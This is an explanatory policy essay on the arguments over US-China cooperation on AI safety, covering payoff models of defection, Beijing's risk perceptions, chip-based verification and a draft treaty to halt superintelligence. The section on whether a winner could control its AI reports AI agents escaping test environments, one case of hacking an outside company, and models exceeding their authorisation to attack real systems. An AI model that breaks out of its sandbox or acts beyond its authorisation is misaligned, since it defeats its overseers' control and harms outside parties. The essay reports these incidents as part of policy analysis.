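# Safety-concerned hawks' arguments against AI cooperation with China, and the replies

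## The two camps and the kinds of agreement in dispute

American and Chinese companies build almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many of the people who build them, and many outside researchers, think that more advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, either because someone uses them to make a biological weapon or because people lose control of them. Such a disaster would cross borders, so some of them want the United States to agree on limits or safety measures with China. Others, just as worried about the technology, think that China would not keep such an agreement and that it is safer if the United States stays ahead.

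The question became practical in September 2026, when the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down.

### Basic concepts

Training a large AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips, often running for months, and running it for users takes more of them. The processing power these chips provide is called compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, treats compute as the most important ingredient of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. The United States and its allies dominate the supply of compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, will produce only 4% as much compute in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia.

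Export controls are American restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay critical of the policy, recounts how the Biden administration imposed the first sweeping controls in October 2022 and widened them several times. Chinese firms can still get access to restricted chips. Smugglers bring some into China, and firms can use others remotely because the law covers only the sale of chips. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. Washington also licenses some sales. Even so, Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor under American control in whether China closes the gap.

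Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The two countries disagree over what American companies call distillation attacks, in which Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect an American model's answers in bulk and train their own models on them. Anthropic says that this yields near-frontier capability at a fraction of the cost. The company is not a neutral source, because it is a target of the practice and competes with the labs it accuses.

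The lead is the number of months by which Chinese models trail the best American ones. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who led American policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, puts it at eight months in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Anthropic's paper of May 2026 says only "at least several months" and warns that such estimates are uncertain. The same lead in months is a larger gap in capability when AI improves faster. McGuire writes that models' hacking capability doubles every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead is a fourfold difference, and the 18- or 24-month lead that he thinks tighter export controls could secure would be a difference of roughly 23 or 64 times. Nobody can measure capability that exactly, but differences of this size explain why people who expect rapid progress argue over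 a few months.

Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry and was the main reason progress had sped up since about the summer. It supports arguments on both sides. Anthropic reasons that a compute advantage will compound, because more chips allow more experiments and AI systems will increasingly run those experiments themselves. A country that is ahead could then pull further ahead. Amodei also fears that the process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems it produces.

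### Who belongs to which camp

Safety-concerned hawks, or the "race camp", accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic but hold that the United States must stay ahead of China. Cooperation advocates hold that the United States should seek agreement with China on limits or safety measures for AI. Several people hold both positions.

Another, more familiar kind of hawk thinks the danger from AI itself is exaggerated. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, named Chinese dominance as the greatest risk that AI poses, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown in September 2026 and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Reuters' *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. For someone with this view, a slowdown has drawbacks and almost no benefit,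 so even a treaty that China fully obeyed would be a mistake. A safety-concerned hawk has reason to welcome such a treaty but doubts that anyone can get it. That doubt rests largely on claims about Chinese conduct and about inspection, which evidence can support or undermine.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the hawkish position its best-known statement in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel 2024), a reply by the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, quotes both halves of it. Aschenbrenner called the control of AI systems much smarter than people an unsolved problem, and said that failure could easily be catastrophic. He also wrote that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first", where AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The two statements seem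 to conflict, since hurrying to build a machine that nobody can control could itself endanger liberty. Hawks usually reconcile them by arguing that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of that time to work on safety. In a close race, Anthropic argues in its paper, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing and governments hesitate to regulate them.

McGuire reaches a similar position but stresses misuse more than loss of control. He warns that a terrorist group that used AI to build a biological weapon could devastate both countries, and he accepts that dealing with such risks will eventually require cooperation. But he thinks Beijing will not negotiate in good faith while it believes it can catch up, so he would pair a narrow dialogue on safety with much tighter export controls.

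By the definitions above, Amodei is both a safety-concerned hawk and a cooperation advocate. In 2017 he warned that a race between the United States and China could create a "perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to The Cairo Review. By early 2025 he was defending tighter chip controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models in some respects. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he later proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. He has told CBS News that he holds "a hawkish position on China", which Shultz (2026) reports with some scorn in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Washington to pursue coordination with Beijing on AI safety while keeping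 the export controls. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, overlooked his support for coordination and called his September essay a "Cold War playbook".

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, are in the other camp. After DeepSeek released a model that matched one of OpenAI's, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the rational American response was collaboration. A month later, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, they proposed that both governments back a single laboratory. Salib (2026) takes a harder line in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. He says that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United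 States must be ready to use a threat, which he calls throttling, to bring about a mutual one. McGuire also wants leverage, but he would use it to widen the lead before any serious negotiation, while Salib would use it to get the deal.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, makes the most far-reaching proposal. It has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at every kind of mental work.

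Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, are harder to place among the advocates. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, and discussed it on a Lawfare podcast. The paper relies heavily on deterrence, in which a state holds back from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage the project. This kind of restraint requires little trust and can work without a signed agreement. Wang is even harder to place. In January 2025 he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI war". In November 2026, by then chief AI officer at Meta, he wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a vastly superior intelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control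 of military SI*.

The case for cooperation has two main strands. Brakel argues that if racing might kill everyone, Americans included, then agreed limits may serve American interests better than winning would. He adds that a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive military advantage may attack first. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) draws on the nuclear precedent. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and the arms race that followed led to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which President Kennedy put the odds of disaster at between one in three and even. Safety-concerned hawks can accept much of this, but they often disagree with the advocates about when to cooperate. Anthropic, for example, supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they will go best when the American advantage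 is large.

### From an incident channel to a halt

"Cooperation" can mean anything from setting up a telephone line to abandoning a technology. The table lists five commitments, from least to most demanding.

| Undertaking | What the United States gives up | What China gives up | What needs checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Some secrecy about its own accidents | Some secrecy about its own accidents | Very little: whether someone answers, and whether a warning is true |
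| Exchange of testing practice | Know-how about finding dangerous abilities in a model | Some secrecy about how its labs and regulators test models | Whether the tests took place, if either side relies on the results |
| Joint safety research | Exclusive use of the findings, some of which may also improve models | Exclusive use of its own findings, and some control over its researchers' contacts | Which knowledge and tools leave the project |
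| Coordinated slowdown | Speed, and part of its lead if China cheats | Speed, and the chance to catch up while the limit lasts | Large training runs, and the use of AI to do AI research, inside both countries' labs |
| Halt on superintelligence | The prospect of a decisive advantage, and large commercial gains | The same prospect, and with it any hope of overtaking the United States | All large stocks of advanced chips, secret projects, and other countries |

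The two governments have already agreed in principle to the first of these. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes statements from both governments that promise a bilateral channel for incidents. The American statement uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Trump prefers the first term for AI in general, so the wording does not mean that the two sides have agreed on anything about superintelligence in the technical sense.

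Testing practice is also among the aims that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed for the November talks in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) expects such work to be largely technical and notes that both states can contribute, since the American standards agency develops evaluation methods and Chinese regulators assess chatbots before licensing them. But Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. American officials also have reason to be cautious about sharing tests, because a good test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack partly shows how to get that help.

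Werbach suggests joint research on problems that trouble both governments, such as how to trace or disable an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) once criminals have it. Scientists from the two countries already meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would also be called research, but the United States would give up much more. If both governments backed the best laboratory in the world and shared its results, the American lead would largely disappear.

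A coordinated slowdown limits development itself. Amodei calls this pacing, under which companies would keep training models but take adequate time to make them safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. If the United States and China slow down by the same amount and both comply, the country in front stays in front, so Salib expects Beijing to refuse a deal that locks in the current ranking. Washington worries instead that only American companies would slow down.

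A halt has to bind more than two countries. One participant in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Contain and verify* describes a halt as a mutual commitment to stop the creation of superintelligence, and says it must ultimately hold for everyone on Earth to mean anything. Even if the United States and China complied perfectly, every other country's chips and researchers would still have to be accounted for.

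Limits on how armies use AI fall outside this scale because they don't restrict AI development. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire calls that pledge sensible but probably unique, because he sees no other military field in which the two countries would forgo the advantages of AI. Bessent has since said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would go well beyond nuclear weapons, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes it, so it is weak evidence against McGuire's view. Werbach, who is more hopeful about cooperation, also doubts that either country would stop using AI in its own cyberattacks.

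### Four objections and where they apply

Safety-concerned hawks raise four main objections to an agreement with China, all of which appear in some form in McGuire's essay:

- **Defection:** Beijing would gain by cheating, because it could go on developing AI while the United States held back.
- **Verification:** The United States could not detect the cheating.
- **Track record:** China has broken earlier promises and would break this one.
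- **Catching up:** Talks or a slowdown would give China time, and perhaps technology, to close the gap.

The force of these objections depends on the kind of agreement proposed. If the objection about verification were entirely correct and China could hide any project it liked, a halt would be nearly worthless. One hidden project could produce the system the agreement was meant to prevent, and the country that had complied would face it unprepared. A channel for reporting incidents could still be useful. If Chinese officials concealed an accident, American officials would know as much as they would have without the channel. The main danger would be that someone in Washington took silence to mean that nothing had gone wrong. The objection about defection is also weaker against a channel, since a government that fails to use it gains no computing power or development time.

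The objection about catching up also applies to less ambitious kinds of cooperation. McGuire recalls that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 talks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. If Beijing values such meetings mainly as a chance to ask for chips, even a modest agenda carries a risk. McGuire would still let the dialogue go ahead, but with export controls off the agenda.

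The success of a modest agreement is weak evidence that an ambitious one would work. McGuire denies that the nuclear pledge is a template for agreements that would constrain China's development of AI. A working hotline would be similarly weak evidence, because a government can answer every call and still have strong reasons to cheat on a halt to AI development.

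## The incentive to defect

The argument that Beijing would gain by breaking an agreement on AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI could give one country a decisive advantage, one that would let it dominate its rivals militarily or economically.
2. If one country goes on developing AI while the other holds back, the first country gets that advantage.
3. Beijing knows this.
4. Therefore Beijing would cheat.

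Amodei asserts the first premise in his September essay. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the essay, quotes his warning that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

The conclusion follows only if Beijing also thinks racing is safe enough for the prize to be worth having. A government that expected a secret AI project to escape its control would have a reason to keep the agreement even if it could cheat undetected.

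### Defection and breakout

Defection means secretly or openly breaking an agreement that the other side is keeping. It can be gradual, as when a laboratory trains models slightly larger than the agreement allows and hides the results.

Breakout is a dash from compliance to a decisive capability before the other side can respond. A country might obey every limit for two years while buying chips for permitted uses, such as running chatbots, and then switch them all to training a new model. The other side might notice within days and still be too late. The danger depends on whether the dash takes less time than the other side needs to notice and catch up. Recursive self-improvement could make the dash very short.

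If both countries froze development and China then cheated, it would first have to close the American lead, which McGuire thinks is eight months, while an American laboratory that cheated would be ahead from the first day. The second premise therefore applies better to American cheating than to Chinese cheating, at least while the lead lasts.

### A worked example

Game theorists describe situations like this with two simple games, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers the stag if the others stay at their posts, so he cheats by going after a hare only when he doesn't trust them to stay. A player in a prisoner's dilemma is tempted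 to cheat even when he trusts the other to cooperate.

In an illustrative example, the United States and China each choose to restrain AI development or to race. Leaving aside any danger from AI itself, each side gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Nobody has measured the real values.

Let p be the chance that racing causes a catastrophe and L the loss each side would suffer from it. If either side races, both face an expected loss of pL, because a catastrophe would cross borders.

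| What happens | Payoff to a country | pL = 0 | pL = 2 | pL = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races, the other restrains | 4 − pL | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Both race | 1 − pL | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| It restrains, the other races | 0 − pL | 0 | −2 | −5 |

When a rival races, a country always does better by one point if it races too, because it bears the risk either way. Hawks often make the same point by saying that if AI destroys everyone, it hardly matters who built it, and if it doesn't, it matters a great deal who was first. This reasoning is sound when the other side is certain to race, but it fails when the other side would have held back, because then the country's own decision to race creates the danger.

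If the rival shows restraint, racing yields 4 − pL and restraint yields 3, so restraint is better when pL exceeds 1. The game is then a stag hunt, whereas it is a prisoner's dilemma when pL is below 1.

In the stag hunt, a country's best choice depends on q, the probability it assigns to the other side showing restraint. The expected payoff is 3q − (1 − q)pL for restraint and 3q + 1 − pL for racing, so restraint is at least as good when q is at least 1/(pL). That threshold is 50% at pL = 2 and 20% at pL = 5.

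Two AI safety researchers have given estimates that could stand in for p, though imperfectly, because both cover the danger from AI overall and p is only the part that racing adds. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Tribune's *TechTonic*. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation at roughly one in three, a figure he calls intuitive, according to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026).

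The value of L is at least as contentious. In the example, a country that restrains while its rival races loses 3 points compared with mutual restraint, before counting any catastrophe. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is twice as bad as being left behind would set L at 6. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if p is one in ten, which makes pL 0.6, and a stag hunt if p is one in three, which makes pL 2. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as being left behind would set L at 30, and even a one-in-ten chance would make pL 3. So a hawk and an advocate of cooperation can agree on the chance of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to race, because they disagree about how much worse extinction would be than Chinese dominance.

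The chance of being caught lowers the expected payoff from cheating. Suppose the side that complies has a probability d of discovering the cheating early enough to join the race, after which both race. The cheater gets 1 − pL if caught and 4 − pL if not, for an expected payoff of 4 − 3d − pL. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when d is at least (1 − pL)/3. If Beijing sees no risk, a one-in-three chance of being caught is enough to deter it. If it puts pL at 0.5, a one-in-six chance is enough.

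Countries also need less trust in each other when they can detect cheating. At pL = 2, a country with no means of detection needs at least a 50% chance that its rival will comply in order to cooperate. If each side has a 50% chance of catching the other in time, a one-in-six chance of compliance is enough, because a cheater gains less and its victim loses less.

These low thresholds hold only if a breakout is discovered while the other side can still respond, so one that it sees but cannot answer counts as undetected. The side that complied must also be able to start racing again at once, which would be hard if it had dismantled its data centres or lost its researchers. The likelihood of timely detection in practice depends on inspection methods.

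### What each side thinks the other believes

Each government acts on its own estimate of the danger and has to guess the other's. Suppose Washington puts pL at 5 but thinks Beijing puts it at 0.5. Washington then expects Beijing to race whatever Washington does, so it races too, even though it considers racing very dangerous. If Beijing also puts pL at 5 and has made the same mistake about Washington, both will race although each would rather have held back.

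Washington must know that Beijing is frightened, and must also think that Beijing knows Washington is frightened. If Beijing doesn't know this, it will expect the Americans to race and will race itself. President Trump made this harder in September 2026, when he called the growing concern about AI's dangers a "hoax", according to the L.A. Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*. A Chinese official who took him at his word would conclude that the American estimate of p was close to zero.

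A government can also express alarm without giving anything up. Even one that saw no danger could claim to be afraid in the hope that its rival would slow down. Actions that require a sacrifice, such as limits on its own laboratories, are better evidence of what a government believes.

### Whether an advantage would be decisive

Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects mainly that Amodei never explains how a better model would lead to military domination. Drones need minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains as well as software, and a country can be ahead in one of these and behind in others. An advantage's value also depends on whether it works outside a benchmark, whether the other side has countermeasures, and whether it would survive the next model release. One lead that he says would matter is a system that could attack American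 weapons and infrastructure through their computers while American systems could neither stop the attacks nor recover from them.

Hawks can answer that he is describing ordinary technological competition, and that recursive self-improvement would be different. A country whose AI systems did years of research in months might also solve its manufacturing and supply chain problems. Nobody has seen this happen, so the answer rests on a forecast.

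The worked example depends heavily on how much racing alone is worth. If it were worth 3.2 instead of 4, restraint would be the better reply to restraint once pL exceeded 0.2. If it were worth 10, pL would have to exceed 7, and a government that saw no risk would comply only if it expected at least a seven-in-nine chance of being caught in time. The hawks' argument is therefore strongest for systems that could overturn the balance of power by themselves, and much weaker for ordinary gains in capability.

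### Whether the winner would control what it built

AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national power would also be the hardest kind to control. Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI could escape human control but treats the same systems as obedient tools of the state when discussing China. If nobody could control such a system, the country that built it would not gain that power.

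Incidents in 2026 give this worry some support. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that take actions on a user's behalf, broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't know until Hugging Face told it, according to the L.A. Times. Chinese models have behaved similarly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

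These were failures by present-day systems, and people contained them. An official at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, made much the same point in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), a commentary on AI systems that overstep their limits. The official wrote that the incidents don't prove a general loss of control, and that some of the tests were run with the protections built into public products switched off. But in its own tests, the institute found that some frontier models, under particular conditions, exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems.

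Amodei replies that the danger depends on who is racing. In the passage Bauschard quotes, he says that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are carefully preventing. If he is right, p is lower when the United States races alone with a comfortable lead than when China races. If pL were only 0.5 in that case, the United States would get 3.5 from racing alone, more than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, and an agreement would leave it worse off. The July incident counts against this view because it happened at one of the American companies that are supposed to be preventing such risks, though it does not show that Chinese laboratories are as careful.

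### How Beijing sees the risk

There is good evidence that Beijing understands the stakes of the competition. In April 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, described military AI as a key front in the rivalry between great powers, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). He wrote about AI again on 13 September, in a magazine run by China's internet regulator. He calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition" in the article's opening, which Cowhig translates in *2026* (2026). He also cites President Xi Jinping on seizing the initiative in that competition.

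Whether Beijing fears losing control of AI is much harder to tell. Chen's article is the fullest account so far of how a senior Chinese security official sees the dangers, and Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, a report in a Singaporean newspaper, lists the six he named:

- Hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to threaten the country's political security.
- AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier.
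- It makes espionage and leaks of secrets worse.
- Countries with an advantage use it to hold back the technology of others.
- AI strains the government of society.
- It transforms warfare.

The list does not include AI escaping human control. The nearest item is the fifth, which in the fuller text reproduced by JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) covers opaque algorithms, unclear responsibility for automated decisions, and laws that lag behind the technology. The L.A. Times described the article as a warning about "runaway AI capabilities", which goes beyond Chen's list. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) is closer to the list, reporting that Chen sees the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

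Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, drew the hawkish conclusion that Beijing was approaching the talks as part of a rivalry rather than as a shared humanitarian mission. His remarks appear in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report.

Other parts of the Chinese state have written about loss of control directly. The Straits Times traces the idea to a safety framework of September 2024, which did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later, regulators added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that on 1 September, less than two weeks before Chen's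 article, an official of the internet regulator named "extreme loss of control" among the main risks and cited recent cases of AI agents escaping their test environments. The official also listed the "technological hegemony" of certain countries and their export controls.

The strongest language came in mid-November from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the warning the strongest statement on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may see the warning as only the journal's view, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

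Other official voices put development first. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that China should not restrict AI development because of "one fear or another". That wording comes from sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian report that relays the South China Morning Post. He would restrict only systems that could exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. This exception is narrow, but it covers the systems that worry safety researchers most.

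The vocabulary makes these statements hard to compare. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) notes that Chinese writers have no established definition of "loss of control" for AI and generally use the term for any failure to meet a standard of control. An official who uses the phrase may mean human extinction or a malfunctioning office assistant. The meaning is clear in the 2024 framework and the *Qiushi* article, which describe what would happen, but not in Xi's sentence.

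China experts disagree about whether Beijing wants to negotiate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the L.A. Times that China is increasingly worried about loss of control and seems more willing to discuss an agreement as it falls behind. An American official told the newspaper that Chen's assessment matched private thinking in Xi's government. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed that the Party would not want an uncontrollable AI to undermine its rule. But he thought it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would want to negotiate a solution, particularly when it believes it is behind.

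Remler's distinction matters because a party whose first concern is staying in power might put a very high value on L and still prefer to handle the danger through its own regulators. China has begun to do this. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines asking developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour by AI agents. Such rules require some sacrifice from Beijing, so they are better evidence than speeches that it takes the risk seriously. A slowdown would require a much larger sacrifice, however, and the official line on slowing down is hostile. Infobae reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman dismissed American warnings about China's AI industry as "threat narratives".

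This evidence makes it unlikely that Beijing puts p at zero, but it doesn't show that Beijing puts pL above 1. Beijing's view may also change. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) found that the balance between control and growth in Chinese policy has shifted in cycles with the leadership's view of the country's technological and economic position. An agreement that depended on Beijing's fears might not last if those fears faded.

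### Whether Washington has the same incentive

The four-step argument isn't specific to China. A Chinese planner could replace "Beijing" with "Washington" and reach the same conclusion, with some evidence to support it. According to VOA, Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. Sarah Heck, head of public policy at Anthropic, told a forum in September that "you cannot do safety from second place".

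Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat and adding sanctions and export controls. She also criticises Beijing for not publicly setting out an agenda for the talks. But according to jacquesthibs, Trump has since said, after meeting Xi in November, that the two of them would "do some joint guardrails".

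Hawks can reply that the United States would find it harder to cheat in secret than China would. Employees resign from American AI companies and criticise them in public, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September, and journalists follow up their claims. If Beijing is more likely to catch American cheating than Washington is to catch Chinese cheating, China has more room to act on the same temptation. The reply is reasonable for commercial laboratories but weaker for a classified government project, whose staff could go to prison for talking.

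### Goldstein and Salib's case against racing

Goldstein and Salib argue that a close race is a reason to stop racing, even for a country that cares only about its own interests. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent is still at the starting line, may sensibly run. If both are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should, because each would be giving up a chance at the money to avoid a serious chance of death.

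Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that AI differs from a footrace because a bigger lead brings a bigger prize. An AI system 5% better than the rival's might capture an extra 5% of the world economy, while one 10% better might capture 20%. They call this momentum, meaning that each further step is worth more to the side already ahead. They accept that a country well ahead should race harder. But they argue that two level countries should still call a truce, because each investment brings its smallest return at that point and the opponent can match it.

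This argument holds even if AI itself poses no danger. In the worked example, it means that mutual restraint, with a payoff of 3, is better than a mutual race, with a payoff of 1. A hawk can agree, because the same is true in a prisoner's dilemma. The problem arises after both sides agree not to race, when one side holds back and the other is free to race alone.

Goldstein and Salib's answer is the joint laboratory, in which the two countries would share control and profits equally and get the best models at about the same time. They argue that building the most powerful systems takes so much industrial capacity that it is hard to hide. Each side would only need to know that no secret project had overtaken the joint one, which is easier than tracking every model in both countries. They cite New START, the nuclear treaty under which the United States and Russia checked each other's arsenals,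 and admit that its checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. If they are right about secrecy, the one-in-three chance of detection that deters even a fearless cheat looks attainable.

Hawks also reply that the reasoning is sound but the race is not level. Even in early 2025, Goldstein and Salib thought the best Chinese model was a generation behind the best American one. If McGuire is right about an eight-month lead and AI has momentum, their own analysis implies that the United States should press on. How strongly it supports him depends on how long the race will last, which nobody knows. Eight months might be most of the time left if recursive self-improvement is close, but very little of it if that is decades away. Pressing on may also frighten the country behind into acting first.

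The footrace leaves out the danger that worries both camps, because its winner always survives. If there were a one-in-three chance that the winner got shot as well, even the runner half a mile from the finish would do better to stop, provided the other runner stopped too.

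## Whether compliance could be verified

Even a government that wanted to cheat might hold back if it expected its rival to notice in time. McGuire, who was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during the first Trump administration, doubts that this could work for AI. He writes that any agreement to limit Chinese AI would be "impossible to verify". He doesn't explain why, and the phrase could mean several things:

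- Nobody knows a method that would work.
- Methods exist, but they are not ready for use.
- The methods that would work are too intrusive for the two governments to accept.
- Inspectors would discover the cheating too late for anyone to respond.

An ambitious agreement would be pointless if nobody knew how to verify compliance, but if the methods only needed a few years of engineering, governments could start that work now. McGuire seems to think that detection is possible under some conditions. Later in the same essay, he predicts that China would be far more likely to comply if the American lead were wider, because it would fear that superior American models would detect violations.

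Verification is adequate if it detects a violation early enough for the other side to respond, even if it misses others that matter less. An agreement can therefore survive small violations that have no serious consequences, but not a breakout that is complete before the other side can respond. Under the illustrative payoffs for the two countries, a one-in-three chance of timely discovery would be enough to deter even a government that saw no danger in AI.

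### What inspectors would have to see

An agreement might limit chip stocks, large training runs, automated AI research or improvements in algorithms. The table ranks these from most to least visible.

| What needs checking | What makes it visible | What hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | A few companies make the chips and keep sales records | Smuggling, resale, and owners whom nobody has identified |
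| Large training runs | Thousands of chips in one place, with heavy power use and cooling | Small or concealed sites, and prohibited work that resembles permitted work |
| Automated AI research | Records of what models are doing, at sites that inspectors can enter | It needs fewer chips than training, and AI workers are easy to copy |
| Algorithmic progress | Researchers, their notes and their publications | Many experiments need only a handful of chips |

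New chips are the easiest to monitor because their production depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory onwards. They also think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years.

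Chips already in use are harder to find, even when their owners are known. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a government could do better.

Experts usually measure a cluster's computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, so a large training run is hard to hide. Automated research is easier to hide because it runs existing models, which takes fewer chips than training new ones.

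Algorithmic progress is the hardest part of AI development to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers had developed around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, an amount that Scher calls effectively undetectable. But some of the most important ideas do need large experiments, because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. Scher also thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could advance the frontier.

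### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of 15 articles that could stay in force for decades. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, published it in November 2025.

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

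The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Its main limits are:

- Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would review the code and check that it used only techniques from an approved list.
- Runs below 10²² would need no permission.
- Further training of models that existed before the agreement would be illegal above 10²³ operations.

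The last limit is lower because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and anyone can download many of them. The draft's main limit is also strict enough to forbid a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which took a Chinese company about 3×10²⁴ operations.

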